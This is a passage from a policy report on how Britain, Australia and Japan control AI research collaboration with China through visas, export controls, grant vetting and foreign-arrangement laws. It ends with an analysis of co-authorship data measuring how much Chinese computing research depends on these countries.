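In July 2025, Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, told MPs that many of the rules leave the risk assessment to academics, who lack the information that the security services hold (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Academics also have their own priorities, such as publishing, winning grants and getting promoted. Hüsch called RCAT "fairly poorly staffed" for the number of requests it gets.

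The government's figures only partly support the complaint about staffing. With 13 advisers for 155 institutions, each adviser looks after about 12, and 500 cases in four years is not an overwhelming number. But universities start most cases, so the total is a poor guide to how many risky projects never reach RCAT. The team's 2025 survey found that institutions were more confident about research security than in 2023, though they were assessing themselves.

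### One AI project, step by step

Suppose a professor in Edinburgh wants to work with a laboratory at Beihang on vision models that run on cheap chips. A Beihang doctoral student would spend a year in Edinburgh, UKRI would fund the British side, and the two teams would share code before publication. A Chinese drone company would pay for an exclusive licence to the results.

The student needs an ATAS certificate to visit. If it were refused, the student could still work on the project from Beijing and join the meetings by video.

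The shared code is probably not on a control list. But Beihang has deep ties to the defence industry, so a careful research office would ask the End-User Advisory Service about it. If the service replies with a letter of concern, the British university should apply for a licence. If the government refuses, the professor cannot send the unpublished code but can still publish the finished paper.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) has no list that bars collaboration with Beihang University. A British university must show that it has assessed the partner and the risks, and can then decide to proceed.

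The government could call in the company's licence under the National Security and Investment Act, as it did in the Manchester case, and the licence is perhaps the part of the plan it would be most likely to block. The register does not apply, because nobody is trying to influence British politics. The university can ask RCAT for advice at any stage, and RCAT would probably warn against much of the plan.

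A British university can work with a civilian group at Tsinghua without any official's approval if nobody travels, no company is involved, and the teams release their code as they write it. ATAS doesn't apply, there is no sale to examine, and code that is already public needs no export licence. If UKRI is paying, its conditions still require due diligence. One university might turn the project down because of Tsinghua's defence work while another welcomes it, and both would be following the rules.

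### The funder that MI5 named

None of these checks was well suited to a case that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made public on September 30, 2026. In a rare "espionage alert", it warned universities about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), which it linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. According to *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026), a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley, MI5 believes that CGTRI exists mainly to fund research that improves the ministry's spying technology. MI5 had identified more than 100 academics linked to British institutions who had contributed to CGTRI-funded projects. The topics included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding messages inside other files).

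Some of the academics may not have known that CGTRI was funding the research. It could fund a Chinese laboratory that then brought in a British co-author, so the British university never saw the money or signed an agreement with the funder. Infosecurity Magazine's *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* quotes MI5's advice to trace the funding of any research collaboration with a Chinese institution. This is hard for a professor to do when the co-author may not know the source either.

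The alert will also make it hard for researchers who keep working with CGTRI to plead ignorance under the National Security Act 2023. The Act makes it a crime to help a foreign intelligence service, or to accept a benefit from one, if the person knows or ought reasonably to know what they are doing. Britain still has no list like Canada's, but it has now named one research funder, and researchers who ignore the warning risk a criminal penalty, which is harsher than losing a grant.

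The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to the head of every British university, asking them to help staff end all arrangements with CGTRI, according to London Loves Business' *British spies warns academics after Chinese intelligence plot uncovered*. Several universities then asked their academics to disclose current or past links, according to Infobae's *Las universidades británicas piden a sus académicos revelar vínculos con China* (2026). The Chinese embassy rejected the accusations as invented.

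MI5 has not published the evidence behind the figure of 100, and the number does not show how much the research helped Chinese intelligence. Contributing to a project could mean designing its central method or writing one paragraph of a paper. But the case shows that due diligence can fail even when everyone on the British side acts honestly.

### Mixed signals and a missing strategy

Universities have had trouble working out what the government wants from them. In November 2025 the government chose four fields for scientific cooperation with China, and AI was not among them. The choice showed universities which projects ministers would welcome, but it changed no checks, and academics could still work with Chinese colleagues on AI under the existing rules.

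At a July 2025 hearing, James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested sorting technologies into tiers, with Britain working with China on health and climate change and taking more care elsewhere. But a university could not decide on a particular project from such a list, because much health research now uses or develops AI.

The same month, MI5 warned Parliament that Chinese intelligence officers were trying to recruit people with access to it, and ministers announced new measures against spying, according to the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*. But Britain also had a trade interest in keeping ties open. The government's annual report on export controls describes its 2025 licensing for China as consistent with its "China audit", a review of the relationship. The review noted that China and Hong Kong together were Britain's third-largest trading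 partner.

In February 2026 MI5 briefed vice-chancellors on foreign interference. The UK government announced £3 million for measures that included a new route for university leaders to report concerns directly to government and the security services. The Department for Education's *Protecting UK higher education from foreign interference* (2026), published on February 9, gives guidance to staff. This package was largely meant to protect academic freedom from foreign pressure rather than to prevent the transfer of AI know-how, although the guidance also covers research security.

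The government has promised a Research Security Strategy to bring all this together. In April 2024 the heads of MI5 and the National Cyber Security Centre briefed the leaders of 24 universities, and the previous government promised to consult on stronger protection for sensitive research, according to the UK government's *Government to launch new consultation to protect UK universities from security threats*. At the July 2025 hearing the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said that, as far as she knew, nothing had come of that promise.

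In November 2025 Narayan promised that the strategy would present "a single, coordinated Government view" for the first time and would appear "when it is complete", according to Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2025). Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy still described it as "upcoming" in March 2026, and Universities UK, which represents the universities, expected it later in the year. The government does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

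Observers can therefore only guess at the strategy's contents. A RUSI commentary from December 2025 expected a larger RCAT and more contact between security officials and academics, and argued that the strategy should go further. The strategy might also settle whether Britain should name institutions to avoid. In November 2026, MPs complained that the system "lacks agility and speed" and makes cautious universities give up potentially valuable collaborations (Times Higher Education, *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’*, 2026).

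## How do Australia and Japan control the same links?

Australia and Japan can both require a licence before a professor shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same building, which Britain generally cannot. Their other controls mostly differ. Australian ministers can refuse a visa, a research grant or a university's agreement with a foreign partner, and in 2026 they used the grant and agreement powers on universities more than in any earlier year. Japan relies mainly on its trade-control law and on what researchers declare about themselves, and its universities do much of the checking.

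### Guidelines that Australian universities helped to write

Australia began with advisory guidelines from the University Foreign Interference Taskforce, which universities and government agencies set up in 2019. The taskforce published the guidelines that November and revised them in 2021. Under them, universities should vet foreign partners, collect declarations of foreign ties from staff, train people to recognise approaches from foreign states and protect their computer networks. According to the Department of Education's *Guidelines to Counter Foreign Interference in the Australian University Sector*, each university should apply these measures in proportion to its own risk, so a small teaching university can do less than one with a quantum laboratory.

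Australia's revised guidelines leave a lot to the university. Campus Morning Mail's *They "are proportionate and carefully tailored" says UA president* noted that they set no single list of requirements, though the government may ask a university to show that its approach matches the guidelines. The guidelines give nobody the power to refuse anything, so they have no enforcement record of their own.

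Grants give the guidelines more force. The Australian Research Council (ARC) is the government's main funder of university research outside medicine. Its *ARC Research Security Framework* (2026) assumes that universities follow the guidelines, and the council may look into the risk to its grants when a university's own checks fall short.

### Cancelling a university's agreement

The foreign minister's power comes from Australia's Foreign Relations (State and Territory Arrangements) Act 2020. The Act requires public universities to notify the minister of arrangements with foreign governments and with foreign universities that lack "institutional autonomy". A foreign university lacks autonomy if its government can exercise substantial control over it, for example by requiring its teaching or research to follow official political doctrine. Communist Party committees lead China's public universities,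 so most agreements with them fall under the Act.

A university needs no approval before it signs such an agreement, but the minister can later cancel or change it. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Foreign Arrangements Scheme Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 12,941 arrangements on the public register at the end of 2025, up from 10,694 a year earlier. Universities account for most of them. More than 4,500 involved Chinese universities, according to government data from February 2025 reported in The Straits Times' *Australia's scrapping of university deals with China prompts security debate*.

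Universities also have to check many more links than they report. Future Campus' *More trust for unis to manage their own foreign affairs* includes examples from Rosemary Huxtable's independent review of the Act. Monash University checked 26,000 international links and notified the government of 3,000. The University of New South Wales checked 1,600 and notified the government of 800.

For five years, no minister used the power on a university. By the end of 2025, ministers had made four declarations cancelling or varying an arrangement, all in April 2021 and all about deals signed by the state of Victoria. Two of those deals were agreements on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

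That changed in 2026. In April the foreign minister, Penny Wong, barred the University of Sydney from two agreements to receive anonymised tuberculosis patient data from institutions in Russia and Belarus. On August 10 she cancelled two agreements with Chinese partners. One covered a joint undergraduate science college run by the Australian National University (ANU) and Shandong University. The other covered a University of Queensland project with the Chinese Academy of Sciences on proteins from the stinging tree, an Australian plant. The researchers hoped to use the proteins for pain relief.

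None of the four decisions was about AI. Wong gave no detailed reasons, and the cases are hard to explain from public facts. Brian Schmidt, who approved the ANU agreement as vice-chancellor, said it had "no research capability at all", according to Times Higher Education's *Canberra cancels foreign teaching and research deals* (2026). The Queensland proteins were not on Australia's export-control list, and the university had registered the project more than 30 months earlier. Brendan Walker-Munro, a research security scholar at Southern Cross University, told The Straits Times that officials may have feared someone could turn the proteins into a weapon.

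In late July the US Department of War added Shandong University and four affiliates of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to its list of foreign institutions "engaging in problematic activities". Walker-Munro thought this had probably prompted the ANU decision. If so, an American list affected an Australian teaching programme within about two weeks, even though Australia publishes no such list.

The minister cancelled only two of more than 4,500 Chinese arrangements, though Schmidt expected more cancellations. The annual report does not include any partnership that a university quietly drops after a call from an official.

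### The August 2026 amendments

On August 20, ten days after the cancellations, Parliament widened the Act. The minister can now veto an arrangement on "national interest" grounds, where the test used to be foreign relations and foreign policy. The amendments also extend the scheme to Australian universities' overseas campuses.

The most important change for AI concerns researchers who work together without an agreement between their universities. A parliamentary committee criticised the original bill for leaving them out, and the opposition's foreign affairs spokesman, Ted O'Brien, called the omission "a gaping hole". According to the Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Stronger safeguards for Foreign Arrangements* (2026), universities must now assess whether research projects could harm the national interest or conflict with foreign policy.

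Accounts differ on how far this goes. The minister's announcement describes a duty on universities to have policies and processes for managing the risk, while Times Higher Education's *Enhanced research veto powers rushed through Australian parliament* reports that the government's veto itself now covers projects that researchers organise on their own. Under either account, an Australian professor who writes a machine-learning paper with a friend at Tsinghua by email, without a grant or contract, may have to tell the university. Canada, Britain and Japan have no general rule of this kind.

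Critics objected mainly to the wording. The Act does not define "national interest", and Walker-Munro complained that a university gets no reasons and no right of appeal. Queensland University of Technology wanted the law to tie the term to security, economic and foreign policy factors, so that a future minister could not cancel harmless projects for ideological reasons. The Group of Eight, which represents Australia's leading research universities, supported the national interest test in its *Go8 submission to the Review of Australia's Foreign Relations* (2026) but asked for clear guidance on which foreign universities lack autonomy.

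The amendments also let the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, assess a university project for the minister without telling the university. Previously ASIO had to notify a university of an adverse assessment, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australian Universities, and the Coming of Educational Counterintelligence* (2026). A university that loses an agreement will find it even harder to learn why, or to choose its next partner more carefully.

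### A licence to share technology inside Australia

Before 2024 Australia controlled exports of listed technology but mostly did not control what people passed to foreigners on Australian soil. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 created three new offences, and they took effect on March 1, 2025:

- Section 10A covers supplying listed technology to certain foreign people inside Australia without a permit.
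- Section 10B covers passing on listed goods or technology that had already left Australia, from one place abroad to another.
- Section 10C covers services related to listed military items that an Australian provides to foreigners abroad.

Section 10A matters most in a university laboratory because it requires a permit for some conversations and shared files. It applies only to technology on the Defence and Strategic Goods List, which covers weapons and dual-use items. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison.

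The foreign person must also be "non-exempt". Under the Department of Defence's *Rules for supplying DSGL technology within Australia* (2024), that means someone from a country not on the Foreign Country List who holds no security clearance from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand or the United States. The list has about 25 countries, including Japan, South Korea and most of western Europe. China is not on it, so a Chinese visitor normally counts as non-exempt.

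Australian universities won an exemption for fundamental research. The *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* defines this as basic or applied research whose results the researchers intend to make public, or would ordinarily publish, and which is not subject to disclosure restrictions for security or defence reasons. A team that plans to publish its work on training a vision model would normally qualify. Most AI work is not on the control list, so it would not need the exemption.

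The exemption is weaker for a project with a company or a defence agency that can block publication for security reasons. It also depends partly on intentions, which can change when a student's side project turns out to be useful to the military. There appears to be no public record of a university researcher being prosecuted under the new offences, and Defence does not appear to publish how many permits it refuses to universities.

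### Visas for people who study or work on critical technology

Australia's visa screening resembles Britain's ATAS but is part of the ordinary visa application. Since April 1, 2024, the home affairs minister can refuse certain visas if there is an "unreasonable risk" that the applicant will cause an unwanted transfer of critical technology. The government has named seven kinds of critical technology, including AI, quantum technology and robotics, according to Migration Alliance (2024), a group for migration agents.

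The rule applies to anyone seeking a student visa for a research degree. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Critical technology*, it also applies to a range of work, training and temporary activity visas, and to some permanent ones. A Chinese engineer joining an AI company in Sydney can therefore face the same check as a doctoral student, whereas in London ATAS would usually not cover the engineer. Applicants fill in no extra form and pay no extra fee, and many will not know they were checked unless an official contacts them.

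A second check applies to students who move to a research degree or thesis topic in a critical technology. They need the minister's written approval first and can lose their visa for starting without it. The rule does not cover coursework master's degrees, although one in machine learning may teach a great deal.

The minister can also cancel a visa later. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement* (2022) describes cancellation as mandatory once the minister finds an unreasonable risk, except for some protection visas. The statement counts a transfer as unwanted if it would harm Australia's security or defence, or public health and safety, among other outcomes.

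Home Affairs does not appear to publish refusals or cancellations on this ground, so outsiders cannot tell even roughly how many people the visa power has stopped. That makes it the hardest of the Australian measures to judge, though it is probably the one that most often decides whether a Chinese AI researcher gets into an Australian laboratory.

### Thirteen refused grants

The ARC checks applications for security risks before it funds them. It first screens each one for links to critical technology, possible military uses, geopolitical sensitivities and the applicants' foreign affiliations and funding. It then looks more closely at the risky ones, using public sources and advice from other agencies, and asks the university to remove or manage the risk. If that fails, the ARC refers the application to the education minister, who can refuse it.

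This leaves more room for safeguards than Canada's STRAC policy, but it reaches further back. The minister must consider whether anyone on the project "has, or has had" an association with a foreign university, government body, military or intelligence agency. A job at Beihang that ended ten years ago could count against an application.

The ARC's risk indicators also include the "extent, nature and currency" of an applicant's collaboration networks, including co-authors. A professor's past co-authors can therefore weaken a grant application, although the ARC does not name the people who would count against an applicant. Under the framework, any doubt that remains after all the checks is resolved in favour of the national interest.

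On May 14, 2026, the education minister, Jason Clare, told Parliament that he had refused 13 grant applications. The Australian Research Council's *Update on Research Security* (2026) lists six for Discovery Projects, which fund basic research, five for Linkage Projects with outside partners and two for equipment. Clare withheld the names of the researchers, universities and topics, so nobody outside government can say how many of the 13 concerned AI or China.

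The 13 refusals were more than double the number on security grounds in any earlier year since the ARC began in 2001, according to Spill's *The government has blocked funding to 13 research projects for security reasons*. Part of the rise may be due to timing, because Clare announced the refusals from four funding rounds together. In February he had not yet used the power.

Far more applicants had to wait. A 2024 law had moved most funding decisions from the minister to an independent board but still let the minister veto grants on security grounds. Times Higher Education's *Grant delays feared as ARC ramps up 'due diligence'* (2026) reported in February that processing times for key schemes had grown by up to six months as the ARC took on its new security duties. The delays affected many researchers whose work had nothing to do with China.

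### Japan asks who pays the researcher

Japan mainly uses the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, under which the trade ministry, METI, licenses exports of listed goods and technology. The law has long treated passing technology to a "non-resident" inside Japan as an export. But a foreigner normally becomes a resident after six months in the country, or immediately on taking a job at a workplace there. Before 2022, a professor could therefore teach controlled technology without a licence to a Chinese doctoral student who had been in Japan for six months, even if the Chinese government was paying for the degree.

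METI closed this gap by clarifying how it reads the existing law. Since May 1, 2022, a university must treat a resident like a non-resident if the person falls into one of three categories:

- The person has a contract with a foreign government, company or university and has to follow its instructions.
- The person receives large benefits from a foreign government. The yardstick is a quarter or more of annual income, and a government scholarship can count.
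- The person acts in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

A researcher who also works for a Japanese employer falls outside the first category if the parties agree that the Japanese employer's instructions take priority.

Nationality does not matter in any of the three. A Japanese professor with a second, salaried post at a university in Shenzhen can fall under the rule, while a Chinese professor whose only job and income are in Kyoto does not. This makes the rule less open to charges of ethnic profiling than a visa rule. However, it usually does not cover someone who feels loyal to a foreign state, or fears it, but takes no money and signs no contract.

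Universities do the checking, normally by asking new staff and students to sign a declaration and comparing it with records they already hold, such as a CV. METI does not expect them to carry out police-style investigations, and the system, like Canada's, depends on people signing honestly. For the third category, universities mostly depend on a warning from the ministry.

The clarification did not add any technology to the control list. Japan also exempts technology that is already public and technology shared in basic scientific research. It defines basic research as work on the principles behind natural phenomena that does not aim to design or make a specific product. Australia's exemption depends on publication and also covers applied research, so a team that openly publishes its design for a controlled chip could be exempt in Australia but still need a licence in Japan.

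### The Foreign End User List

Unlike Australia, Japan names institutions. METI's Foreign End User List, which includes Beihang, covers organisations that the ministry suspects of involvement in developing weapons of mass destruction or missiles. The ministry revises the list regularly, and the January 2025 edition had 748 organisations in 15 countries and regions.

The list supports Japan's "catch-all" control on unlisted goods and technology, which works much like Britain's. A listing does not ban exports to an organisation, but an exporter must apply for a licence unless the item clearly will not serve a weapons purpose. A professor in Osaka would find it much harder to justify sending Beihang unpublished code for a drone's flight controller without a licence than code for sorting medical records.

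In October 2025 Japan widened its catch-all rules for conventional weapons. Until then, an exporter to a country such as China needed a licence under these rules only if METI told it to apply for one. For some sensitive items, the exporter must now also apply if it knows of a military use. This brings Japan closer to Britain's military end-use control, although the change targets industrial goods and will seldom apply to an AI paper.

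Unlike Canada's list, Japan's applies whoever pays for the research, but it only makes the exporter stop and justify the transfer.

### Declarations and conditions on research money

In April 2021 a Japanese government council chaired by the chief cabinet secretary adopted a policy on research integrity, out of concern that researchers were accepting foreign posts and money without telling their universities. People who apply for competitive public research funds must now declare all their other funding, including money from abroad, and all their affiliations, including second jobs and places in foreign talent programmes. Applicants who hide any of this can lose the grant and be banned from reapplying.

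The policy does not forbid these ties, so a professor can declare a visiting post at the Harbin Institute of Technology and still win a grant. Funders use the declarations mainly to check whether applicants are overcommitted or already have money for the same work. How much the policy helps security therefore depends on whether anyone at the university reads the forms and asks questions.

Japan sets stricter conditions for research that the government funds for economic security. The largest such scheme, the K Program, grew out of the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 and has a budget of about 500 billion yen. Its projects can set up councils in which officials share sensitive information with researchers. Council members who leak it face up to a year in prison. These protections cover a small number of selected projects, while ordinary grants remain under the declaration system.

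Japan has been moving towards earlier checks. In December 2024 the education ministry set out plans for universities and funders to assess security risks in some of its programmes, and in 2025 the Cabinet Office worked on common procedures for these assessments. The procedures cover how institutions should look into partners and applicants, but do not create a general ban like Canada's.

METI has not published how many deemed-export licences it has refused to universities. The best-known case of a researcher passing technology to China came under a different law. In 2023 police arrested a Chinese senior researcher at AIST, a national research institute, for emailing data on a fluorine compound to a Chinese company. The Tokyo District Court convicted the researcher of leaking trade secrets in February 2025 and imposed a suspended sentence.

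Prosecutors also have reason to be careful with export law. In 2020 they charged executives of Ohkawara Kakohki, a machinery maker, with exporting spray dryers to China without a licence. They dropped the case in 2021, and in May 2025 the Tokyo High Court found that the investigation had been illegal. Prosecutors are probably even less inclined to charge a professor who misjudges whether some unpublished code needs a licence. METI and the universities rely more on training and internal checks than on prosecution.

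### One visiting researcher in Melbourne and Osaka

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher at Beihang studies how to make language models run with less memory. She wants to spend a year abroad while Beihang keeps paying her salary.

If she chooses Melbourne, her main hurdle is getting a visa. Home Affairs screens her application, and AI is one of the named technologies. Officials can refuse her a visa over the risk that she will transfer technology in a way that harms Australia, so they can consider her employer, past work and planned project together. The professor who invited her has no formal part in the decision.

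If the two universities sign an agreement for the visit, Melbourne must notify the foreign minister, who could cancel the agreement. If she joins an ARC project, Melbourne must also report the new foreign affiliation. She is a non-exempt foreign person, so section 10A would apply to any listed technology shared with her. Her topic is probably not on the list, and the team plans to publish.

In Osaka the visa is a smaller obstacle, because Japan has no published visa test for critical technology like Australia's. The important check comes when the university is about to give her access to technology and asks who employs and pays her. She is a non-resident for the first six months and then becomes a resident, but her contract with Beihang puts her in the first of METI's three categories, so the same control still applies.

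That control affects her only if something she receives needs a licence. Research on memory use in language models is unlikely to be listed. But because Beihang is on the Foreign End User List, a careful university would still consider the catch-all rules, and might keep her away from a neighbouring project on drone guidance. She could probably do her own research as planned.

If she resigned from Beihang and took a salary from the host university instead, Japan would treat her as a resident at once. She would then fall outside the deemed-export rule, provided she received no money or instructions from a foreign state. In Australia the resignation might help her a little, but officials could still refuse the visa because of what she did before. An Australian citizen who held the same post at Beihang would need no visa and would not be a foreign person under section 10A, but a Japanese citizen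 with that post could still fall under METI's rule.

### The four countries side by side

The refusals below cover different periods and kinds of applicant, so the country with the most refusals is not necessarily the strictest. Britain's ATAS decides on tens of thousands of people a year, while the ARC's minister sees only the cases that officials could not resolve.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Names institutions? | Covers co-authorship? | Known refusals |
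|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: STRAC policy | A grant to advance a listed technology, plus a current listed tie | Yes, 103 | Yes, for papers from the grant | No figures published |
| Canada: 2021 Guidelines | A federal grant with a private-sector partner | No | No | 36 from July 2021 to March 2024 |
| Britain: ATAS | A non-exempt foreigner entering a listed subject | No | No | 1,343 in 2025 |
| Britain: military end-use control | Unlisted items for military, police or security users in certain countries | No | Only unpublished material sent abroad | 194 in 2025, all exporters |
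| Britain: National Security and Investment Act | Gaining control of a company or asset, including patents | No | No | University of Manchester licence, 2022 |
| Australia: foreign arrangements law | An agreement with a foreign state or a university it controls | No | Universities must assess risky projects under the 2026 amendments | For universities, two cancelled and two barred in 2026 |
| Australia: critical technology visas | A risk of unwanted transfer by the applicant | No | No | No figures published |
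| Australia: Defence Trade Controls Act | Listed technology shared with a non-exempt foreigner | No | Only listed technology outside the research exemption | No university figures published |
| Australia: ARC security checks | Risky ties or technology in a grant application | No | Yes, as a sign of risk | 13 in May 2026 |
| Japan: deemed-export control | Listed technology shared with a non-resident or a resident under strong foreign influence | No | Only controlled technology | No university figures published |
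| Japan: catch-all control | A weapons-related use or user | Yes, 748 in January 2025 | Only unpublished material | No university figures published |
| Japan: research integrity policy | An application for competitive public funds | No | No | No figures published |

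## How much does Chinese AI research rely on partners in these four countries?

Chinese AI researchers write most of their published papers without a foreign co-author. The clearest breakdown by partner country covers computing and mathematics rather than AI alone. At most 12% of Chinese journal papers in computing and mathematics in 2019–21 had a co-author in Canada, Britain, Australia or Japan, about the same share as had one in the United States. Papers written with Chinese co-authors make up a much larger share of the four countries' own research, including around a quarter of British AI papers.

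These figures count joint papers, which are a poor guide to how much Chinese researchers rely on their partners. A Chinese researcher who co-wrote a paper might have been able to do the work alone. The figures also miss visiting students who learn a great deal in a city such as Melbourne but never publish with anyone there.

### From authors' addresses to national shares

Researchers measure collaboration using a database of papers, such as Web of Science or the free OpenAlex. They pick out the AI papers and credit each one to every country listed in its authors' addresses. A paper with addresses in Hangzhou and Toronto, for example, counts as Chinese-Canadian.

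Estimates of China's reliance on foreign partners depend heavily on the database and the definition of the field. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Recent Trends in China's Collaborative Research with Developed Countries* (2026) cites a count by Clarivate, the company that runs Web of Science, of 39,982 Chinese computer science papers with foreign co-authors in 2018–22. That is about 8,000 a year with all countries combined. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK's AI research collaborations done with China* (2025) reports that the British Council and Universities UK International found 30,590 joint computer science papers with Britain alone in 2019–24, or about 5,100 a year. This would be an implausibly large part of Clarivate's total if Britain is only one partner among many. The British figure probably includes conference papers and uses a broader definition of the field. A share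 is therefore meaningful only if both counts come from the same source.

Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) links authors to the country of the institution where they worked at the time of publication, not the country they come from. A paper by a Chinese doctoral student in Melbourne and a former supervisor in Hangzhou therefore counts as an Australian-Chinese collaboration.

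Several common practices make China look more dependent on foreigners than it is:

- An author can list two employers. Gómez-Espés, Färber and Jatowt (2025), in *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science*, kept every institution that an author gave. Under that rule, a professor in Chengdu with an honorary post in Sydney can turn a paper by an all-Chinese team into an international one.
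- Some studies treat Hong Kong as a separate place, so a paper by authors in Shenzhen and Hong Kong counts as foreign collaboration.
- The data that Our World in Data uses cover only papers with an English title or abstract. Papers entirely in Chinese seldom have foreign co-authors, and leaving them out raises the foreign share.

The largest omission from databases of published papers is the work that companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek keep secret, along with the engineers who do it. Foreign professors seldom take part in this work, so estimates based on published papers probably overstate how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on these professors.

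Counting by address also causes at least one error in the other direction. Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, publishes many papers with Chinese universities. These papers count as purely Chinese by address, although an American company pays for half of the team.

Analysts also have to decide how much credit each country gets for a joint paper. If a Japanese and an American institution write a paper together, whole counting credits each country with one paper, while fractional counting credits each with half. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* uses a fractional method, so a paper by one Australian and one American adds more to the link between their countries than a paper that also has three German authors. Whole counting shows how many papers a country contributed to, which suits a question about exposure, but it gives a minor contributor the same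 credit as the team leader.

### The four countries' share of Chinese papers

Foreigners helped to write 32.8% of China's computing and mathematics papers in 2019–21, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. That was above China's average of 25.6% for all fields. NISTEP's *我が国の研究活動の国際化の状況* (2025), a presentation by the Japanese government's science policy institute, divides the foreign share by partner for the same years. Multiplying the two figures gives each partner's share of all Chinese papers in the field:

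| Partner | Share of China's computing and maths papers with foreign co-authors | Share of all China's computing and maths papers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.6% | 11.3% |
| Britain | 12.1% | 4.0% |
| Australia | 10.4% | 3.4% |
| Canada | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Japan | 4.3% | 1.4% |

The four countries' shares add up to 11.7%. The true total is somewhat lower, because a paper with authors in Beijing, London and Sydney counts once for Britain and again for Australia. Britain, Australia and Canada were China's second, third and fourth largest partners in AI research. Japan tied with Taiwan, behind Singapore.

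These numbers are an imperfect measure of AI research because they cover only journal articles and reviews, while AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. They also include a lot of mathematics and computing unrelated to AI.

They are also several years old, and the foreign share has probably fallen since. Across all fields, about a fifth of China's papers in international journals had foreign co-authors in 2024, according to an official Chinese report covered by China Daily. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the foreign share fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 subject categories it could analyse, and attributes this mainly to the growth of China's own output. If China publishes twice as many papers and the number with foreign co-authors stays the same, the foreign share halves. The effect of policy is a separate question.

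China produced under 5% of the world's AI papers in 2000 and nearly 36% by 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), which used fractional counting. Across the 74 technologies that ASPI tracks, US scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 but only slightly more than a quarter by 2024. The four middle powers together may now be a bigger partner for China than the United States is, though no dataset here shows that directly for AI.

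### The same papers from the other side

A country's exposure to a partner is the number of joint papers divided by the country's own total:

exposure of A to B = (papers with authors in both A and B) ÷ (all papers with an author in A)

According to NISTEP's figures for all fields, China published about 135,200 papers a year with foreign co-authors in 2019–21. These were 25.6% of its output, so its total was about 528,000 a year. British researchers co-wrote 12.5% of China's papers with foreign co-authors, or about 16,900 a year. Britain published 93,419 papers a year with foreign co-authors, which was 72.4% of its output, so its total was about 129,000.

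- Britain's exposure to China was 16,900 ÷ 129,000, or 13.1%.
- China's exposure to Britain was 16,900 ÷ 528,000, or 3.2%.

The same steps for Japan and the United States give this comparison:

| Partner | Joint papers with China a year | Share of the partner's papers | Share of China's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16,900 | 13.1% | 3.2% |
| Japan | 8,500 | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| United States | 53,000 | 12.8% | 10.0% |

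Clarivate separately counted 84,491 joint papers between China and Britain in 2018–22, which also averages about 16,900 a year.

Both shares count the same joint papers, so they differ only because the two countries' total outputs differ. China published about four times as many papers as Britain, so joint papers made up about four times as large a share of Britain's output as of China's. These shares don't measure who contributed more to the joint papers. The ratio between them grows whenever China's output grows faster than its partner's, whatever either government does about research security.

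Joint US-Chinese work makes up almost equal shares of American and Chinese AI research, so a break would disrupt both to a similar degree. A break between China and either Japan or Britain would disrupt a much larger share of Japanese or British research than of Chinese research.

In computing and mathematics, the gap for Japan is even wider. China was a partner on 33.7% of Japan's internationally co-authored papers, while Japan was a partner on only 4.3% of China's. By the same NISTEP measure, China was a partner on 38.6% of the United States' papers, and the United States on 34.6% of China's.

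The best-known figure for AI comes from *The Chinese Research Landscape*, a 2025 report from the British Council and Universities UK International. It found that papers written with partners in China rose from 16% of Britain's AI output in 2018 to 24% in 2024, according to the passage Coe quotes in *UUKi and the British Council consolidate what we know about UK-China research*. Times Higher Education instead described the 24% as a share of Britain's AI collaborations, and gave 18% for 2018.

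Nearly three-quarters of British papers in all fields have a foreign co-author. If the proportion is similar in AI and the 24% is a share of all British AI papers, Chinese researchers co-author about a third of Britain's international AI papers. If the 24% is a share of international collaborations, they co-author only about 17% of all British AI papers. The first reading fits the report's wording better, and a third would be close to Japan's figure for computing and mathematics.

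Some specialities are far more exposed than average. According to Clarivate data cited by King's College London and reported by Times Higher Education, 45.5% of British papers on automation and control systems in 2017–21 had a China-based co-author. Engineers use control theory to steer robots, drones and missiles, so Britain relies most on China in a field that research security officials have good reason to examine closely.

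Australia and Japan also shifted their joint AI research towards China before most of the rules took effect. ETO's *Singapore's no exception*, which uses data on AI papers from 2016 to 2021, found that both countries did more joint AI research with the United States than with China at the start of the period, and more with China than with the United States by the end.

### More or less than size would predict?

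A rising share can mislead, because almost every country will write more papers with China as China publishes more. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, tried to remove this effect. They used nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to build a network for each year, linking countries that wrote papers together. They then calculated how many joint papers each pair would have if countries kept roughly the same number of partners and collaborations but chose partners at random. The resulting z-score is the gap between the real and expected number, in standard deviations.

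On this measure, Britain moved away from China and towards the United States between 2000 and 2021. This is consistent with the British Council report's figures, because Britain wrote more and more papers with China, but fewer than the growth of Chinese research would predict. Australia moved towards China, while Canada and Japan moved closer to both China and the United States. China and the United States wrote many papers together, but collaborated less than their size predicted, and the gap between actual and predicted collaboration widened.

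This is a better test of closeness than a raw percentage. It is less useful for measuring exposure, since a British laboratory with a quarter of its papers at stake is just as exposed if chance would have predicted a third. The data stop in 2021, before Canada's STRAC policy or Australia's visa test existed.

### Leading conferences and highly cited papers

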